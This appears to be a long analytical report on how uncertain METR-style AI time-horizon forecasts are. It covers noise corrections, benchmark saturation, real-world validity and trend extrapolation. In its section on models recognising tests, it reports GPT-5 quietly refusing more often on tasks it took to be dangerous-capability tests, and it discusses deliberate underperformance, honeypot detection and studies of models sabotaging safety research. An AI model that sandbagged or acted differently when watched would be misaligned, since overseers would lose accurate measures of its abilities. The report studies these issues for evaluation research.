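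Nobody can remove the noise from the data to measure its effect, so Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise, using a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Barry made 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, fitted the curve to each copy, and extended the resulting trend back to zero noise. This lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. That estimate is very uncertain, because doubling the existing noise raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and extending the trend to zero noise means guessing about a region with no data.

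Together, these adjustments move the estimate to the bottom of the published interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, METR's usual curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Two of the alternative curves give 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below the interval. Barry's conclusion that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the interval holds for each change alone, but only barely when several are combined.

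Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. In the example of the six-hour task, two people gave up after eight hours, which suggests that the task would usually take longer than six. Kwa explains that METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but accepts that including them would raise the estimated task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from 29 November, found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If that correction and Barry's rough 30% reduction for noise both applied to Opus 4.6, and they simply multiplied, its horizon would be about 11 to 12 hours, close to the original estimate.

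ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals around models' horizons by only 14%, because uncertainty about the choice of tasks was already so large. But that figure covers only errors that vary from task to task, and a systematic error would be more serious. If METR's contractors as a group were slower or faster than the right comparison group by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is quite possible. Kwa says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, and according to METR's results page, someone already familiar with a project would also need less time.

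### How saturation widens the interval

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. Opus 4.6 passes 98% of its runs on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, so those tasks barely help to estimate its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Only tasks near that length are much use, and METR has few of them for the best models. This shortage already existed in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had just 14 tasks in that range, as shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot*.

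METR's intervals have grown as a result:

| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | To 2025 | Varies | About a factor of 2 either way | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (corrected in March) | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
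| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | No reliable upper limit | – |

METR measured Opus 4.5 with its earlier set of about 170 tasks and Opus 4.6 with the current 228, so the extra tasks did not narrow the interval for the newest model. When METR announced the larger set, it noted that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models' abilities. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the set nearly saturated.

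The intervals are lopsided as well as wide. For Opus 4.6, the upper bound is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the lower bound is less than half of it. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 66 hours comes entirely from extending the fitted curve past the data. The lower bound is better supported, because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. A developer with a threshold at a four-hour horizon could reasonably conclude from these results that Opus 4.6 had crossed it, but could not tell whether it had crossed a threshold at eight hours.

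The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks. In reply to the April blog post, METR staff said they had not done so because it is hard as well as expensive. Timing humans on just part of HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. METR and Epoch AI had also built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but models partly saturated it during development, and its tasks were less representative than the existing ones. In one reply, METR staff accepted that the real horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the current set could measure accurately.

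Mythos Preview is the last model in the series. METR added it on 8 May 2026, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. In October, Nguyen and Fithian wrote that METR's chart had ended with Mythos. In November, METR published a broader assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

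### Why the trend is firmer than any single point

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Errors in the horizons can have little effect on the doubling time because every model is given the same test.

If METR has overestimated all its task lengths by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the error raises the whole trend line by log₂ 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. At 129 days per doubling, correcting the error would delay the date when the trend reaches any given horizon by about 155 days.

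Shared tasks also make comparisons between models more certain than the published intervals suggest. The April blog post objected that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable. METR staff replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for both. If two students sit the same exam and one does better throughout, we can tell who did better without knowing exactly how hard the exam was. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally capable. Kwa agrees that the error on a comparison is smaller, but only "a bit", and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

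The trend also covers such a wide range that a factor-of-2 error at one end changes the doubling time by 15% at most. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, and 4.1 months if it were 24. The models in between reduce the effect further. By contrast, a forecaster who started from Opus 4.6 alone would have to allow for any horizon from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at the 129-day rate.

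Even the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found has little effect on the overall trend. They calculated a measure of each model's ability that doesn't depend on human time, rescaled it, and found that it followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. They do not dispute the exponential growth, which is not a product of the fitting method because the fit doesn't use release dates. But they think METR's chart may track this general ability more closely than it tracks task length in hours. This matters little to someone who wants to know how fast models are improving, but it matters more to a developer whose threshold is a number of hours.

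Errors that grow with task length could distort the trend more, because the newest models are also the best, and their horizons depend on long tasks. Kwa reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short and recent models' horizons look too short as a result. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

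Errors in estimated task length distort measured growth most over short periods. If METR had overestimated the length of its long tasks by a factor of 2 relative to its short ones, it would have counted one doubling too many among the 7.5 since GPT-4. The published horizons grew by only 1.3 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released two and a half months apart, and METR used a different set of tasks for each.

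## Uncertainty about whether test scores reflect real-world ability

Validity uncertainty is doubt about whether a test result reflects the real-world ability it is meant to measure. Even a perfectly measured time horizon would apply only to METR's tasks, but a developer usually wants to know about other work, such as that of its own engineers or a criminal.

Adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark cannot remove this uncertainty, because the new tasks differ from real work in the same ways as the existing ones. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours on a benchmark, with a 95% interval of 6 to 24 hours, but a horizon of only three hours on a company's projects. Using four times as many tasks would halve the random error on a logarithmic scale, narrowing the interval to 8.5 to 17 hours. The company would then be more confident in a figure that is four times too high for its projects.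 It could find the error only by trying the model on those projects.

Four things can separate a score from the ability a developer cares about:

| Cause | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tasks are tidier than real work | Too high |
| Testers fail to get the best out of the model | Too low |
| Developers train models on similar tasks | Too high |
| The model recognises the test | Too low if it refuses or holds back; too favourable if it behaves better than it would in use |

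### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 because, in the words of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". Hours are easier to interpret than a percentage score, but METR measures them on self-contained tasks with clear goals that a program can check. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that their goals may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

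Models do worse as tasks become more like real-world work. According to METR, they had less success on the messier tasks in its original study, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check. A March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes* looked at AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bugs in public software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these fixes.

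If maintainers rejected half of the passing fixes at every task length, no model could have a 50% horizon for acceptable work, because even a model that always passed the tests would succeed only half the time. The rejection rate probably varies with task length, though, and maintainers also reject fixes written by people. METR concludes only that a naive reading of the scores may overstate how useful agents are without human feedback or better elicitation.

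METR's human completion times add to the overstatement because its contractors know less about each task than the people who would normally do it. An employee who knows the project might need only 40 minutes for a task that METR lists at two hours.

A measured horizon that overstates an agent's ability to do messy office work can also understate its ability to do exactly specified work. Cotra describes agents carrying out very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a compiler, that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons.

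### Differences between domains

When METR applied its method beyond its usual software tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen. In a note for METR, Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

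Horizons in the other domains also grew exponentially, so a gap in horizon length can be converted into a delay. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so visual computer use would trail software by 1.9 to 2.3 years if its horizon doubled every 129 days. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, which would put some jobs many years behind software even if their horizons grew equally fast.

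The time a task takes humans may not be the right measure of difficulty in every domain. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI tested models. A job's price should roughly indicate the hours it takes, but prices did not correlate with the models' success rates, and Kwa does not know why. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with diagnostic plots that help readers judge whether the horizons measure what they are meant to, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. These plots use results from the benchmark, so they can show that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, but not that the benchmark differs from real jobs.

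### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's attempt to address the chart's shortage of long tasks and its narrowness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

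*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is slightly faster than the 129-day doubling time in the working-month example, whose trend reaches 40 hours in September 2026. The agreement is reassuring, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

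Models did much worse on the judgement tasks, which were relevant to automating AI research. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Neither task gives a model the quick, automatic feedback that a programmer gets from running a test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

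A count of useful designs has the opposite problem to a saturated benchmark because it stays at zero until the first success. A forecaster who has only the count cannot tell whether a model nearly succeeded or was nowhere close, and has no trend to extend. These results are good evidence that the models of late 2026 lacked some abilities that a research team needs, but they help little in predicting when models will have them.

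The update's title also warns that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and some of the difficulty is practical. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and suspects that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

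The meaning of a time horizon also becomes less clear for longer tasks. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but none of METR's tasks at the start of 2026 required interacting with a person. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none, and says that METR's tasks don't determine which is right. Experts have to grade work that depends on judgement because it can't be checked automatically, and Lee notes that people already struggle to judge human workers on such tasks.

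### Inside OpenAI and Google

Developers can compare benchmark scores with their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's research and where their performance was uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

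Those last two figures would put the time horizon for checking training runs at more than 50 times the horizon for inference coding, if both kinds of task took people equally long and METR's curve applied with the slope of 0.6 estimated for Opus 4.6. A single average for "research" at OpenAI would hide that difference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of 1 September 2026, Naam estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

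The 12-minute figure is consistent with the success rate Udinmwen reports. With a slope of 0.6, 46% success on three-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes.

However, Naam's ratio compares two different kinds of quantity. The benchmark side is estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than measured on METR's tasks. Using an 80% success rate makes this problem worse, because analysts disagree most about METR's horizons at that level. If Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, a ratio of 33 falls to about 3, even before accounting for how real work differs from tests. The companies' horizons also depend on whether they count the working time of an experienced employee or a contractor.

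Naam's list of replies to the argument includes the objection that real work also contains requests nobody could fulfil. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give to agents are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would cut its 80% horizon by 90%, but its 50% horizon by less than half.

A comparison at 50% is therefore safer. If OpenAI's agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark horizon would be about 40 hours and the internal one 2.3 hours, a ratio of 17. Assuming that 15% of the tasks were impossible would lower the ratio to about 10. These figures are rough and rest on press reports of both results, but they suggest that Naam is right about a large gap, even though the ratios of 33 and 41 are too precise and probably too high as measures of how much real work differs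 from tests.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the leading models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which match each company's models with estimates for the same models. Outsiders lack the comparable data to check Anthropic's position. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

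Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation Naam criticised, objects in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Naam's ratio of 33 fits this view, since it is about five doublings, or 1.8 years at one doubling every 129 days.

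The disagreement is mostly about growth. Naam says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, the gap would keep widening and a fixed delay would be the wrong correction. But four months is shorter than the 129-day doubling time, so a modest error in the June or October estimate could hide most of the expected growth. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down while ability rose. Another year of data on a fixed set of real tasks would do much more to settle the disagreement than a more exact ratio for October.

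### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did on a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. It makes the score too low as a measure of the model's ability.

METR tries to reduce the gap before each measurement. Its staff run the model on a small practice set, choose the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and fix failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, they check whether the model was allowed to process enough text. This removes obvious handicaps, but nobody can show that the chosen setup is the best possible.

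Because the success curve is shallow, a small increase in success rate implies a large increase in time horizon. If better tools raised a model's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, a slope of 0.6 would imply that its horizon had almost doubled, to nearly 24 hours. That equals about four months of progress at the 129-day doubling rate. An increase to 70% would quadruple the horizon.

A test result can also become an underestimate of a model's real-world ability over time, even if the developer doesn't change the model. Customers invent new ways to use a released model, and someone who stole it could train it further.

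### Training aimed at tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many exercises and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Any test that a program can grade can also be used as a training exercise. Kwa concludes that to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, benchmark builders would need more realistic tasks than developers use in training, even though developers have far more resources.

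Keeping the tasks secret prevents a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on the same topics. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this could easily raise a model's horizon, even if the developer didn't intend it, because METR had few tasks in the range that mattered and their topics were public. Recalculating horizons without the public tasks, as Barry did, would not detect this effect, because the private tasks cover the same topics.

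Whether the higher score is misleading depends on how it is used. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily on hacking exercises and its overall horizon rises. Someone who reads this as progress in all software work will expect too much. But the model did get better at hacking, so a developer with a threshold for that skill would be mistaken to dismiss the score as "training for the test".

### Models that recognise a test

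A model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. In work METR published on 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 36 tests of capability and 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell capability tests from alignment tests. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave.

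The effect can lower a capability score. Ivanov quotes an experiment from METR's report on GPT-5, in which testers hid false labels inside some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Again assuming a slope of 0.6, a model that refused a fifth of all tasks, whatever their length, would have a measured 50% horizon less than half its true one. Testers can count open refusals and correct for them, but it would be much harder to correct for a model that tried less hard without saying so. METR has described monitors for deliberate underperformance as well as for cheating.

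When a model recognises a test of its behaviour, the result is more likely to look too good, because the model can avoid a honeypot and still misbehave elsewhere. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The study separately examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. The difference matters because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

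More realistic tests reduce this uncertainty. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) used honeypots built from coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software. Gemini models rarely recognised these as tests, and when they did, it was usually because a prompt encouraged them to act independently, not because of the software. Outside evaluators seldom have access to a developer's internal software, so often only the developer can run the most convincing tests of its models.

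### Opposite errors for productivity and safety

A developer may use the same test score to forecast how much work AI will save and to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Overestimating the model's ability is the more harmful error in the productivity forecast, because the company may promise a product too early or hire too few engineers. In the safety decision, underestimating it is worse, because the company may release a dangerous model with weak protection. Dividing a benchmark time horizon by ten may therefore be sensible when forecasting productivity but reckless when choosing safeguards.

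The two purposes also call for different success rates. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked, and can try again, may need only 20%. With a slope of 0.6, a model's horizon is ten times as long at 20% success as at 50%, and a tenth as long at 80%. For Opus 4.6, that means about 120 hours for the attacker and 1 hour 10 minutes for a user who needs 80% reliability. The 120-hour figure is speculative because METR's longest task took 30 hours, but the attacker's horizon is clearly longer than the user's.

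The messiness of real-world tasks may not protect against misuse. Breaking into a computer system has a clear goal, and the attacker soon finds out whether it worked, so it can resemble a benchmark task more closely than most office work does. The gap between benchmarks and research at OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that a high hacking score overstates the danger.

Developers can measure a model's usefulness more directly by having people work with it. In a pilot that Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud ran for METR, each participant had eight hours to make a training program run faster with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot avoids converting a time horizon into saved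 labour, but it covers one task with an easily measured result, so it is also uncertain whether the speed-up applies to other research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. Staff saw them during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. Internal use served as a further test, but the model was already acting inside the company when staff discovered the failures.

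Validity uncertainty can also change a forecast's date by more than most measurement errors. The model of AI research in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variable for how well gains on measurable proxies carry over into real value. If AI's judgement about that carryover improves slowly, the model predicts that AI will outperform top human experts by February 2029. If it improves as fast as AI's judgement about which small experiments will work at scale, the date moves to June 2027. A company planning its revenue could reasonably use the later date, but its safety staff would need to be ready for the earlier one unless they had good evidence against it.

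## Uncertainty in extending a trend to a future date

A developer that knew exactly what its current models could do would still have to guess how fast later models will improve. Its forecasters face parameter uncertainty about how many months AI capabilities take to double and structural uncertainty about whether that doubling time is constant. They also have to predict the inputs to AI progress, including computing power, better algorithms and the help AI gives to AI researchers.

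### A worked example from early 2026

If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, the wait for a target is

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

After its correction of 3 March 2026, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The long-run doubling time was about seven months and the recent one about four. The table shows how long the best models would then take to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours):

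| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7 months | 27 months | 52 months |
| 12 hours | 4 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 5.3 hours | 4 months | 20 months | 34 months |
| 66 hours | 4 months | 5 months | 20 months |

Starting from 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a working month and 7.4 to reach a working year. If each doubling takes seven months instead of four, the trend reaches the working month 11 months later and the working year 22 months later. Starting from 5.3 hours instead of 66 adds 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at the four-month rate, for any target.

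With these figures, uncertainty about the rate matters more than uncertainty about the starting level for any target beyond about 350 hours. A developer worried about a threshold just above its current models would gain most from measuring their level better, but for a distant threshold it would gain more from a better estimate of the rate. The comparison is rough because 5.3 to 66 hours is a 95% interval, whereas the two doubling times are only rival estimates.

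The two errors can also have the same cause. If METR overestimated only the newest model it measured, a forecaster who fitted a line through that point would start too high and make the line too steep. Both errors would make the predicted date too early.

Uncertainty about the target affects the forecast date in the same way as uncertainty about the starting level. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough to automate a company's coding or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those targets are 10.2 doublings apart, which is 3.4 years if the horizon doubles every four months and six years if it doubles every seven.

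### How the estimated doubling time changed

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that line gave a 167-hour horizon in 2030, as METR recalled in January 2026. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024. Later estimates were mostly shorter still:

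| Date of estimate | Source | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt | 2025 only | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | METR, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| January 2026 | METR, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | METR, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days |
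| November 2026 | METR, in press reports | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

The drop from 165 to 131 days came mainly from the change in tasks, since most of the models were the same. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two rates describe slightly different trends.

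The forecast date depends on the starting year used to fit the trend. Covering the 3.8 doublings to a time horizon of one working month takes about 25 months at METR's rate for all models since 2019, 16 months at the rate since 2023 and 11 months at the rate since 2024. The 95% interval for the rate since 2023 gives 13 to 20 months. Changing the starting year therefore moves the date across a 14-month range, twice as wide as that interval, which doesn't account for the choice of starting year.

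The horizon's estimated doubling time keeps falling as forecasters drop older models, which suggests that growth has sped up. If the doubling time were constant, changing the starting year would affect the estimate only through noise. Forecasters are then uncertain about the structure of the trend (how the doubling time changes) rather than the value of a single parameter (a fixed doubling time).

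Cotra faced this choice in a forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. A four-month doubling time would have implied about 37 hours, so the median fell between the two estimates, closer to the one from the long-run rate.

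### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead tested how well curves predicted later data. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to data on earlier AI models, checked its predictions against models from the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

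Three of the four capability measures studied showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions across these three, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

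The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent training on such conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

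The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. Developers should be cautious about applying the faster rate to areas such as persuasion or laboratory work, but they have better reason to apply it to hacking, where success is easy to check.

A trend that has accelerated may not keep accelerating. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace followed by a new constant rate, while a hyperbola describes growth that keeps getting faster. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

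### Several curves fit the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to METR's results, using models up to GPT-5.2. The curves fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years:

| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
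| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are most useful for comparing the curves. Moss's data ended before Opus 4.6, and Moss seems to have defined a month as well over 167 hours. Moss points out that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human completion times as exact.

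The three growing curves give dates that differ by ten months for the nearer target and 31 months for the farther one. The S-curve makes the biggest difference because it levels off before reaching either target. A forecaster who gives the S-curve a 20% chance must also give at least a 20% chance that the trend never reaches the capability, and averaging the other three dates leaves out that possibility.

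Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly changed the estimate of that date from Moss's initial assumption, so a date taken from this curve mostly reflects that assumption.

METR prefers a curve with a constant doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that this curve fitted much better than a hyperbola or growth by a fixed number of hours per year. In a reply to Moss, a METR researcher guessed that a constant doubling time or slight acceleration would best fit the full data since 2019. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still scored about equally. All four fitted poorly at a bend in the data around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that two lines fit better than one smooth curve.

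METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes this and reports that an S-curve had by far the lowest error of the three shapes it tried. The S-curve also had a lower error than METR's exponential, but the paper concedes that this comparison isn't rigorous because its own model has more parameters. The errors were also measured on the data used to fit the curves, so they are weak evidence of which curve predicts best.

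A ceiling would in any case be hard to see in advance. On a logistic S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached:

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − horizon ÷ ceiling)

If time horizons had a ceiling of 167 hours, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be at only 7% of it. An initial doubling time of 4 months would have lengthened to 4.3 months, well inside METR's interval of about 3.5 to 5.3 months. It would reach 8 months only when the horizon was half the ceiling. Forecasters would therefore see clear signs of a plateau only a doubling or two before the ceiling, at horizons too long for METR's early 2026 tests to measure.

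By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. That rules out a ceiling just above the early 2026 level, but not one at tasks of a few hundred hours. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that the main question is whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A series of S-curves, each starting before the last one flattens, can look like steady exponential growth for years.

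### Faster-than-exponential growth

Growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential, when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and every later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months

A small change in r has little effect on near dates and an enormous effect on distant ones. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 with a first doubling of four months:

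| Each doubling compared with the last | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours | Wait for 250,000 hours (125 working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 13 months | 22 months | 31 months |
| Same length | 15 months | 30 months | 57 months |
| 10% longer | 17 months | 41 months | 117 months |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings would take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The horizon would become infinite in June 2029.

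The AI Futures Project argues that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. That AI's time horizon would be infinite. Doubling at a constant rate can never produce an infinite horizon, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. A reader objected that even a superintelligent system is finite, and that its horizon could grow from 10 years to 100 and then to 1,000 without becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project agreed that exponential growth is much more common in general but thought METR's trend was an exception.

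Kwa considers the argument for eventual superexponential growth a good one, but it doesn't establish when that growth would begin. The argument fits a time horizon that doubles steadily until 2035 and then rises much faster, and it fits equally well one that began to depart from steady doubling in 2024. These two cases have very different consequences for a developer choosing safeguards for 2028.

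*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how superexponential growth could be a passing phase. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement takes less time, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are as short as machines can make them, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. It finally slows as AI approaches the limits of what is possible. A superexponential curve could predict the middle phase well even though AI never reaches the curve's infinite endpoint.

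The horizon can also grow faster because of how researchers measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If difficulty also rose slowly for tasks longer than a day, horizons would rise sharply even if models kept improving at the same pace.

### How the AI Futures model works

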